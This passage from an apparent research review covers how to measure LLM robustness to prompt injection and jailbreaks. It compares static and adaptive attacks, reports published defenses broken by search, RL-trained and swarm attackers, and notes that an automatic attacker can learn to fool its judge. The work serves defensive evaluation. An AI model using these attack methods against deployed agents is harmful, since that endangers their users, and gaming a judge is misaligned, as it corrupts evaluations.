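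The two rankings show that the same models can change rank when the attacks change, but they aren't direct evidence of what a filter does, because neither used a filtered set. Participants in the live contest could adapt their attempts to the model they were attacking, whereas most of the attacks replayed on any one model had originally beaten a different one.

The mix of tasks may explain part of the change. In the live contest, Gemini had an ASR of 16.2% in scenarios where it operated a computer through screenshots, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where it used other tools. Only 230 of the 2,679 replayed attacks came from screenshot scenarios, so this weakness had little effect on its replay ASR. But the mix can't explain all of the change, because Gemini would have had the highest live ASR even without those scenarios.

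Uneven effort could also have affected the live ranking, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues think it had little effect, because most models faced between 130 and 160 people and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with a model's ASR.

The ranking of attack strategies changed too. The strategy that imitates a model's own reasoning had the highest success rate in the live contest, but in the replay its rate was 27%, behind three others at around 30%. Dziemian and colleagues advise caution about the replay figures because so many of the attacks came from less robust models.

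### Two defenses that changed places

A clearer reversal comes from *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026), which compares two ways of training a model to ignore prompt injections. Both use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added, and train the model to treat the second like the first. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to write the reasoning and answer it would have given to the clean prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its internal state just before it starts to write matches its state for the clean prompt.

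On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, BCT did better than ACT on all three static benchmarks tested. On the benchmark with the largest gap, the attack success rate was 4.4% with BCT and 29.6% with ACT.

Shah and colleagues then built an adaptive attacker. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections that beat the defended model. The attacker got eight tries at each of 108 new requests, and a request counted as a success if any try worked. This time ACT did better, with an ASR of 37.0% against 57.4% for BCT. The 95% confidence intervals, 28.5–46.4% and 48.0–66.3%, don't overlap.

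One of Shah and colleagues' jailbreak experiments suggests why the two defenses might respond differently to new attacks. They gave the defended models a jailbreak along with reasoning, copied from the undefended model, that already included a decision to comply. ACT-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the BCT-trained models complied. A static test that doesn't alter the model's reasoning wouldn't reveal this difference.

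The reversal on GPT-OSS-20B doesn't show which defense has better worst-case robustness. On AlpacaFarm, the static benchmark that supplied the requests for the adaptive test, four fixed types of attack had an average ASR of 39.3% against ACT. So at least one of them succeeded on 39.3% of requests or more, a higher rate than the trained attacker achieved with eight tries. A real attacker could use both fixed and trained attacks, and nobody has measured how the two defenses compare against that combination.

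ACT's advantage may also come with a drawback. Shah and colleagues counted how often the model ignored the injection and completed the user's task in at least one of the eight attempts. GPT-OSS-20B did so on 68.5% of requests with BCT and 39.8% with ACT.

They ran the same comparison on four other models. The table gives ASRs on AlpacaFarm requests. The static columns average over the four fixed types of attack, and the adaptive columns count a success if any of eight tries worked.

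| Model | ACT, static | ACT, adaptive | BCT, static | BCT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |

The static test works fairly well for a developer who has already chosen a model and wants to pick a defense. It favours the same defense as the adaptive test for every model except GPT-OSS-20B.

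A developer choosing among all ten combinations of model and defense would do much worse. The four with the highest static ASRs, all involving Phi-4-reasoning or GPT-OSS-20B, have the four lowest adaptive ASRs. The rank correlation between the static and adaptive results is −0.56, so on these figures the developer would do better to reverse the static ranking, but could not have known this from the static results alone. Five models are too few to show that this happens generally, and the trained attacker may work better against some models than others.

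### When every score is near zero

Rankings also fail when the attacks are too weak to separate the models. If nearly every attack fails against the strongest models, their attack success rates are all close to zero. Statisticians call this a *floor effect*, and it means the models' order depends largely on chance.

Suppose two models would fail on 1% and 2% of the attempts in a public set, and a tester makes 100 independent attempts on each. On average, one attack will succeed against the safer model and two against the other. The tester will see the right order about 61% of the time, a tie 21% and the wrong order 18%. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 800 attempts on each model. Even then, the tester would know only which model better resists weak attacks.

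For Qwen3-8B, attack success rates (ASRs) near zero hid a large difference between the defenses BCT and ACT. On one static benchmark with 680 test examples, the ASR was 0.4% with BCT and 0.7% with ACT, a difference of about two examples. ACT did better by about one or two percentage points on the other two static benchmarks, and by 35 points against the adaptive attacker.

The order can also reverse when fixed attacks rarely succeed. When Shah and colleagues trained Phi-4-reasoning to resist jailbreaks, fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time against BCT and 1% against ACT, so a static ranking would have put BCT first by about one successful jailbreak in a hundred. An adaptive attacker succeeded about 15% of the time against BCT but 0% against ACT.

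By design, the Arena's selection rule leaves all ten closed models tied at zero on the 95 public attacks. Any order among them on a re-run would depend on which attacks had passed the filter by luck.

Very strong attacks can cause the opposite problem. The adaptive attacker beat the undefended versions of all five models on more than 90% of requests, so its results do little to show which is safest. It also did almost equally well against both defenses on Gemma, and Shah and colleagues could see ACT's small advantage more clearly in the attacker's training record than in the final scores. Attacks separate models best when they succeed against some and fail against others, and a filter that removes everything that works on strong models leaves few such attacks.

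### Training on the public attacks

A developer can also raise a model's place in a public ranking by training it on the kinds of attack the ranking uses. Shah and colleagues trained both defenses on 500 examples of two simple types of injection that also appear in the AlpacaFarm test. On Qwen3-8B, BCT cut the static ASR on that test from 64.8% to 2.5%, but the adaptive attacker's success rate fell only from 96.3% to 94.4%, well within the margin of error. BCT would have moved the model far up a static ranking but left it about as easy for this attacker to beat as before.

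Testing on an unfamiliar static benchmark didn't reveal the problem. Shah and colleagues kept the SEP benchmark out of training, and BCT still cut the attack success rate on it from 73.9% to 4.0%.

However, training on simple attacks can bring real protection. ACT trained the same model on the same examples and had similarly low static scores, but it reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate to 59.3%. The static scores alone couldn't show which method protected the model better against that attacker.

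Publishing only the weak attacks gives developers an easy way to improve their models' rank. Suppose the earlier benchmark, with 90 weak attacks and 10 strong ones, also includes a model C that fails on 20% of attempts with the weak attacks and 80% with the strong ones. Its developer trains it on the public attacks until they succeed only 1% of the time, but the training doesn't help against the strong ones. Model C moves from last place to first on the public set, while strong attacks still succeed 80% of the time.

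Model C would now come first on the full set as well. Its ASR over all 100 attacks drops from 26% to 8.9%, below B's 9.4%, because most of those attacks are public ones that C trained on. Benchmark makers can avoid this by ranking models only on the attacks they withheld, as b3's makers do.

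## When adaptive attackers tested defenses that had passed public tests

A benchmark's makers could avoid the distortions of a filter by publishing every attack they have, but an attacker could still write a new one. The gap between a public score and what a determined attacker achieves therefore has two parts. Let $f$ be a model's attack success rate (ASR) on the filtered set, $s$ its ASR on the full fixed set, and $a$ an adaptive attacker's ASR against it. Then

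$$a-f=(s-f)+(a-s).$$

Withholding the strongest attacks causes the gap $s-f$, which could be large for b3, where the public attacks average 0.18 and the withheld ones 0.56. The gap $a-s$ arises because even the full list of attacks is fixed, while adaptive attackers adjust theirs to the defense, so publishing the withheld attacks wouldn't close it.

The size of each gap depends on how hard the makers looked for attacks. If they find stronger attacks but publish the same weak ones, $s$ rises while $a$ and $f$ stay the same, so the filter accounts for more of the total error and the fixed list for less.

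Nearly all the studies below used public attacks not filtered by strength, so they measured only $a-s$. A developer who relies on a filtered set has to account for both gaps.

### The closest thing to a measurement of both gaps

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring both gaps on one model. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks and encounters prompt injections in the data it reads. They used their weaker fixed attacks to train a new defense and their stronger ones to test it. They also ran six adaptive attacks.

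| Attacks on Qwen3-4B without a defense | Number of attacks | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker fixed attacks | 6 | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| Stronger fixed attacks | 5 | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Adaptive attacks | 6 | 17.5% | 57.5% |

Suppose a benchmark maker had published only the weaker group of attacks. The best public attack would succeed 17.4% of the time. The best withheld attack would raise that rate by 29 percentage points, and the best adaptive attack would raise it by another 11. On these figures, withholding the stronger attacks would cause most of the error in the robustness estimate.

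The comparison is rough, partly because the weaker group's rates come from a pilot run, apparently on the same model. The researchers ran the stronger fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40. They chose cases in which a simple attack had already beaten the undefended model, which probably raised the adaptive attacks' success rates.

The UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart could run a better test, because Gray Swan shared the Arena's full data with them. Either could run the 95 public attacks, the full set, and new attacks of its own on the same model.

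### What happened to defenses for image classifiers

Image classifier researchers went through a similar cycle years earlier. One group would publish a defense against the small image changes that fool a classifier and report that it stopped the known attacks. Another group would then study the defense and write an attack against it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest of these efforts. By its count, Carlini and Wagner broke ten defenses in 2017, Athalye and colleagues eight in 2018, Tramèr and colleagues thirteen in 2020, and Croce and colleagues nine in 2022. It puts the total at more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses.

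The 2018 work concerned defenses that hide the gradients an attacker's search follows, much as rounding did in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER. In 2020 Croce and Hein combined several automatic, tuning-free attacks into one test, which let developers run a reasonably strong check without designing their own attacks.

Nobody picked the defenses at random, so the total of thirty isn't a failure rate. Carlini and colleagues say that academics don't usually regard breaking one defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break several at once. Most defenses probably never face an attack designed specifically for them. When the same researchers searched ten years of papers, they found 211 clearly different defenses with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they got the code from only 46 papers to run. The rest mostly failed because of outdated software or missing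 instructions.

Developers did achieve lasting protection by training the classifier on attacks that they optimised afresh against it throughout training. Nasr and colleagues say that only this kind of training on attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the range of attacks it covered. Training on a list of attacks prepared in advance failed for images, and they found that it also failed for language models.

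A short program finds better attacks on an image classifier than any person could, but language models are harder to attack automatically. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that automatic attacks on language models were slow and expensive and often did worse than skilled people. Many researchers had therefore resorted to testing defenses against fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues judged that defenses for language models were being tested less well than image defenses had been ten years before.

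### Twelve published defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. Three add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four add a separate detector, and two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used the model's gradients, some trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and some had a language model search for better versions of earlier attempts. People also attacked many of the defenses in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automatic attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the target.

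The training-based defense MetaSecAlign had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains models to resist jailbreaks, the attacking model succeeded on 100% of harmful requests. Two of the prompt-based defenses were Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Their ASRs were as low as 1% on fixed attacks and above 95% under the search.

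These figures depend on which model the defense protects. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. Without Spotlighting, that model had an ASR of 5% on the same fixed attacks and 96% under the search. Adding Spotlighting improved the public score to 1% but did not reduce the ASR under the search, which was 99%.

The table gives the results on two other models. The fixed attack was AgentDojo's standard template, and the search could query the agent up to 800 times in each of 80 cases.

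| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
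| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Testing these defenses on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed template would have made them all look perfect. But the template also failed when there was no defense, because it was too old to beat that model. The search beat the model in 47% to 81% of cases.

PIGuard, a detector, held up best on Gemini, at 71%, but it also reduced the share of AgentDojo's tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A developer would have to loosen the detector before using it, and nobody knows how much of its protection would remain.

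Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defenses add no robustness, but their table suggests an exception on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. That drop is bigger than sampling error in 80 cases would normally produce, but it could still be luck, since they report that results vary a lot from one search to the next.

Both people and the search tried to break the agent in 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model. At least one person succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

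The researchers left out defenses that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any outside data, because most of the attacks they chose could not have succeeded against that design. Their results therefore don't show that every kind of defense fails.

### The US government's hijacking tests

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US agency NIST that evaluates AI systems, published a before-and-after comparison with fewer complications. It tested prompt injection against agents, which it calls *agent hijacking*, on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

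CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes new attacks that CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had an attack success rate of 11%, and the strongest new one had a rate of 81%.

Both figures are for the best single attack on the same model, so the increase doesn't come from comparing an average with a maximum. The testers wrote the new attacks without using the set-aside tasks, so the increase doesn't come from tuning an attack to each test case either. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so an attacker could apparently prepare one without knowing exactly what the victim would be doing.

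CAISI also measured the effect of retries. Across five harmful goals, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would almost never fail, so the remaining 20% must come from goals that the agent resisted nearly every time. Averages also may not show how much harm a success would do. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded, while attempts to steal and delete a user's largest files succeeded less often.

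CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US models in CAISI's later tests, though it gives no rates. It uses the Arena's results to argue that security tests must keep changing because attackers keep changing their methods.

### Large and small gaps in 2026

By 2026 many more researchers were running fixed and adaptive attacks side by side. He et al. tested seven existing defenses on Qwen3-4B and, for each one, compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack.

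| Defense | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Average | 21.7% | 41.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 12.4% to 23.9%. The gap was 44 percentage points for PIGuard and 2 for Prompt Sandwiching, so no single correction would work. The ranking of these two defenses also reversed, as did the ranking of the two that Shah and colleagues compared on GPT-OSS-20B.

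The largest gaps come from tests of agents that browse the web. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages with prompt injections, most of them found on real websites. When they replayed these injections unchanged against seven agents, the attacks succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. They then let an attacking program revise each failed injection, for up to 64 tries, and the success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

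The low rates may fairly reflect what such an agent encounters today, because most of the injections are ones that people actually put on websites. But the researchers found candidate pages with an automatic detector and a list of suspicious phrases, then kept a page only if at least four of six votes by language models identified an injection. This process would unintentionally exclude any injection disguised well enough to evade these checks, and such an injection might also be better than average at fooling an agent.

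*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports jailbreak tests of Claude models by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play texts, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded on 8.52% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5.

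Those percentages have different denominators. The fixed rates count six attempts per request, whereas the adaptive rates count each request once, however many prompts the search tried. It is fairer to compare the adaptive rates with the share of requests for which at least one of the six disguises worked. The disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus and 17 times against Fable, so that share is at most 1.0% for Opus and 0.2% for Fable. The adaptive search's success rate was still at least 8 times as high against Opus and 23 times as high against Fable.

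Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's Arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built an attacker out of many cooperating AI agents. Its strongest version succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

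The scenarios were new, however, and in each one the attacker tried to get the model to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging health data during a tutoring task. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions so that a model couldn't resist just by recognising danger. A model might well refuse a harmful action in the same situation, so the better attacker doesn't account for all of the difference between 1% and 34%.

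### When adapting the attack added little

Adaptive attacks tend to raise the attack success rate (ASR) least where fixed attacks already work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the ASR from 15.9% to 80.6% against the defense SnapGuard, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% against another defense, DeAction. DeAction's small increase doesn't show that it is robust, since the fixed attacks already succeeded most of the time.

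A small gap is more encouraging when the attackers' success rate starts low. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a defense that has the model reduce untrusted text to plain factual statements before using it. The defense resisted 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones, so the attackers' success rate rose from 6% to 13%. The adaptive figure comes from 30 scenarios, in which four attacks succeeded. The 95% interval for the share resisted runs from 70% to 95%, so the true gap could be zero or more than 20 points. The attacker also had only ten tries per scenario.

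In one case, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which limits an agent's tools from outside the model, and found an average attack success rate of 4.2% for the standard attack and 2.6% for the adaptive one. The adaptive attack was a single template written by hand, so the paper calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Defenses of this sort may work because of their design rather than the model's judgment.

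*AutoDojo* (2026) introduces an automatic attacker that had some success against most defenses that had stopped a fixed attack. It did worse than the fixed attack in a few cases, mainly against defenses that were already weak.

An adaptive attack isn't necessarily a strong one. For their adaptive tests, He and colleagues chose 40 cases in which at least one of six simple fixed attacks had beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. Their best adaptive attack beat the same undefended model in only 57.5% of those cases. A tester who wants to estimate the worst case should run both kinds of attack and count a case as broken if either succeeds.

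### Retries, old attacks and real adaptation

The two kinds of test also differ in how many tries the attacker gets. A fixed attack usually gets one, while an adaptive attacker may get dozens or hundreds, and extra tries raise the success rate even without adaptation.

In the web-browsing test by Chen and colleagues, this effect could in principle be very large. If each try had an independent 0.49% chance of success, at least one of 64 tries would succeed 27% of the time. With a 4.00% chance per try, that figure would be 93%. Both results are close to the adaptive rates of 31% and 95%, even though the calculation includes no adaptation.

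The calculation surely overstates the effect of luck, because it treats every task as equally easy to attack. In CAISI's test, repeating the attacks 25 times raised the success rate only from 57% to 80%. To find out how much adaptation contributes, a tester should repeat the fixed attack as many times as the adaptive attacker tries.

Another way is to remove the randomness. He and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely next word every time, so repeating the same attack gives the same result and their gaps can't come from lucky repeats. They compared different numbers of cases, but the undefended model gives some idea of how much that matters. Its best-attack ASR rose by 11 points from the fixed test to the adaptive one, while PIGuard's rose by 44, a difference that the choice of cases is unlikely to explain.

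Part of the gap also comes from the age of the fixed attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) ran older public test cases on a recent model with and without several defenses, and no attack succeeded in any setup. New test cases, which nobody had adapted to a defense, succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and between 2.5% and 20% of the time with one. Updating a fixed list can therefore reveal some weaknesses that an old list misses, with far less work than building an adaptive attacker.

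Franco's results support the same conclusion. More than half of the adaptive search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, so much of its advantage may come from writing a fresh attack for each request rather than from long refinement. Against the newer Fable 5.1, the adaptive search succeeded on 8.75% of requests, and a method that rewrites each request persuasively without seeing the model's answers succeeded on 7.63%. Against Fable 5, the rates were 5.02% and 0.42%.

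A tester who used only persuasion would have found almost nothing wrong with Fable 5 but would have come close to the adaptive result for Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model in the later tests, which may account for some of the change.

### Whether the simulated attackers are realistic

The developer of a defense could object that these tests give the attacker advantages that few real attackers have. In some, the attacker knows how the defense works. In most, it can see how the agent reacted to each attempt and try again hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

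Knowing how a defense works seems to help attackers less than one might expect. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues first attacked it on Llama-3.3-70B with a search that used no information about how MELON works, and succeeded in 76% of cases. When the search used full details of the defense, it succeeded in 95%. Hiding the design would therefore have stopped about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded with full knowledge. The participants in their contest didn't know which defenses they faced, or whether there was one, and together they still broke every scenario. In Shkolnikov's test, an attacker with a reconstructed copy of the defense did no better than one that saw only the agent's answers.

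A more serious concern is that these tests gave attackers feedback they might not get in practice. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page may never learn what the agent did with it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not be able to see. Shkolnikov gave even the less informed attacker a judge that reported whether each attempt had worked, and argues that this made the success rate higher than a real attacker would achieve.

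But an attacker can often get feedback elsewhere. Anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial agent, practise on their own account, and then use the finished attack on other people. The 81% in CAISI's test is the best evidence that this would work, because it measures attacks on tasks the attackers hadn't practised on. The objection is stronger for a company's internal agent, which is harder to practise on.

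The query budget also affects how often attacks succeed. Against Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios with 150 queries, compared with 34% for the strongest attacker. But attackers don't need a large budget to break weaker defenses. When the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defense, and an amateur could type that many in a day or two.

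Nasr and colleagues allowed a large budget because they wanted to know whether each defense works at all, but a company deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs to know how much work it takes to break the defense. A defense that raises the number of queries needed for an attack from 13 to 10,000 would be worth having even if it eventually fails. The most useful result is therefore the attack success rate at each of several budgets.

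Some of these tests also leave out protections that real products have. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside the Gemini models, and Franco's tests didn't include the extra filters and monitoring that companies put around their models. The rates apply only to the models or the named defenses, and a complete product may resist attacks better.

The objection is strongest when an adaptive attack success rate is read as a forecast of how often everyday attacks will succeed. The injections that Chen and colleagues found on real websites are a better guide to that, and they rarely succeed. But their low success rate is no evidence of how often an attacker would succeed after picking a particular target and spending an afternoon on it.

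### Testing practice at the end of 2026

Researchers now widely accept that a defense needs an adaptive test. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls such testing "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". Some developers also publish results that count against their own work. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) introduces a detector for unsafe inputs and tests it with an adaptive attack, which succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another. The detector flagged none of the successful attacks, although the attacker hadn't been trying to avoid it. The paper therefore claims only that the detector can catch new inputs from people who aren't adapting to it.

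Adaptive tests are still hard to run. A developer can download AgentDojo's fixed attacks and run them in an afternoon, but Kurakin and colleagues say hardly any published adaptive attackers can be rerun on a new frontier model. Their creators usually keep the code or the attacking model private for fear of misuse. The only open attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce had a very low success rate, even against the previous generation of models.

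Developers who rely on public tools therefore face the same problem with adaptive attackers as with filtered attack sets. A model that withstands the one attacker they can download may be robust, or the attacker may be too weak to find its faults.

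## How to report robustness when attacks must stay private

Benchmark makers can keep dangerous attacks private and still publish scores that reflect them. The most direct way is to run every model on the full set themselves. If they can't do that, they can publish enough about the withheld attacks for users to judge how far off a public score might be. Neither approach covers attacks that nobody has written yet.

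### Scoring models on secret attacks

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs standard tests for AI, released its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues began with 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime and privacy. They sent each request to eight open-weight models, both in plain words and disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones.

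The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. These three may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model, average results for each category of harm and type of attack, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withholds the disguised prompts, the names of the techniques, the code and the details of the judge. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues mention only one such review, in which a member organisation examined the attack code.

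Private scoring removes the error that filtering causes, because every attack counts towards the score. For each technique, MLCommons chose the settings that worked best on three trial models. But the techniques are all known, the prompts are fixed, and the attacker sends only one message and cannot adapt. A determined attacker could therefore do much better than 18.65%.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while four other types did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. MLCommons doesn't yet break these figures down by model because it can't give reliable margins of error for them, so a buyer can't tell which type of attack works best on the model they plan to use.

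The judge's error rates show why outside audits matter. On 859 responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If a share $r$ of responses is truly unsafe, a judge with these error rates would flag

$$0.836\,r+0.379\,(1-r),$$

which is never less than 37.9%. Yet in the main run it flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% to disguised ones. The judge must have made errors at a different rate in the main run, or the published error rates must mean something else. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn readers not to treat the unsafe-response rates as precise, but an outsider can't work out how wrong they are without seeing the responses.

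Secrecy also limits which models a benchmark can cover. MLCommons left out closed models partly because testing them means sending the prompts to another company's servers. Some companies' terms of service may also forbid such tests.

Developers can still overfit to a secret test if they can take it often enough. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model to a private set of 200 attacks, and every version has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. If the results vary independently, the lowest measured ASR will be about 5%. Benchmark makers can prevent this by limiting how often each developer may submit.

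Benchmark makers can also make later audits more convincing by publishing a cryptographic hash of the attack file before testing starts. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes. An auditor can then confirm that the makers didn't swap attacks after seeing the results. The makers should add a random string to the file before hashing it, so nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the file's contents.

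### Sharing attacks with selected organisations

Dziemian and colleagues give each of the Arena's partner companies the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI get all the data. CAISI plans to use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on future contests.

This arrangement lets a company fix its own model and government testers check results that the company might prefer not to publish. But it doesn't correct the public score. University researchers, small security firms and businesses that use agents get only the 95 weak attacks, although they can ask Gray Swan to run a model on the full benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues mention no access for other governments.

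Even the partner companies may miss attacks that matter to them. For example, Anthropic may not receive the attacks that beat GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4, although a few of those attacks also worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Sharing attacks can also bias later scores. A company that trains on the attacks it receives may do better on the full benchmark than a rival that received none, even if its new model is no more robust to other attacks. The organisers could avoid this by withholding a random subset of the attacks from every company and ranking new models only on that subset.

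### Publishing facts about the withheld attacks

A benchmark's makers can tell users a lot about the withheld attacks without showing the texts. They should at least publish the selection rule, including the rating panel and its settings, as well as the cut-off and the number of attacks withheld. The cut-off and the number greatly narrow the range of possible averages over the full set. Publishing these facts takes almost no effort and helps an attacker very little.

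For estimating the worst case, the most useful extra fact is the success rate of the best withheld attack on each panel model. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 attacks, the strongest of the 950 public ones succeeds 28% of the time. If the makers add that their best private attack succeeds 54% of the time, users have a much better lower bound on the worst case and don't need to extrapolate from the public attacks.

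The makers must re-test that attack before they report its strength. Suppose they run 50 attacks five times each, and every attack truly succeeds 50% of the time. There is about an 80% chance that at least one attack will succeed in all five runs. If the makers reported that result, they would give a success rate of 100% for an attack that works half the time. A fresh set of runs on the winning attack removes this error.

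Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two more figures that makers could publish for each family of attacks. One measures how typical the headline ASR is of all the variants tested. The other measures how many more requests succeed under at least one variant than under the best single variant. A developer who defends only against the variant behind the headline ASR may leave the model vulnerable to those additional requests.

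Summary scores describe only the models that the benchmark's makers tested. A developer with a new model still has to estimate how well the private attacks would work against it.

### Converting a public score with reference models

One way to make that estimate is to use *reference models*, which the makers test on both the public and the withheld attacks. Suppose a benchmark has 900 public attacks and 100 stronger ones that its makers withhold, and they publish these ASRs:

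| Reference model | Public attacks | Withheld attacks | All 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Q | 6% | 40% | 9.4% |
| R | 12% | 60% | 16.8% |
| S | 20% | 75% | 25.5% |

A developer runs the public attacks on a new model and gets an ASR of 9%, halfway between Q and R. The midpoint of their scores on the withheld attacks is 50%, so the estimated ASR over all the attacks is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 50% = 13.1%.

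The developer can check the method by leaving out one reference model and predicting its result from its neighbours. On the withheld attacks, this gives 36% for Q and 55% for R, compared with true figures of 40% and 60%. The method seems accurate to about five percentage points.

Suppose another developer trains a model on the 900 public attacks. Its public ASR falls to 2%, but the withheld attacks still succeed 70% of the time. The table would give it the same estimates as P, 20% on the withheld attacks and 3.8% overall, when its true overall ASR is 8.8%. The check did not reveal this problem because the makers tested all four reference models before anyone could train on the public set. A conversion table works only for models whose weak and strong scores have the same relationship as the reference models' scores.

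It also fails when the public attacks are too weak. All ten closed models in the Arena's transfer experiment have an ASR of 0% on the 95 public attacks, by design. On the full set, their ASRs range from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 51% for Nova 1 Premier, and no formula can recover these differences from identical public scores.

Conversion looks more promising for b3, whose makers have already published 34 models' scores on the withheld attacks. Anyone with a few thousand dollars could run the public attacks on several of those models and compare the two sets of scores. This would show how closely the scores are related for existing models, and a developer could then decide whether to trust a conversion for a similar new model.

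### Reporting success at several numbers of attempts

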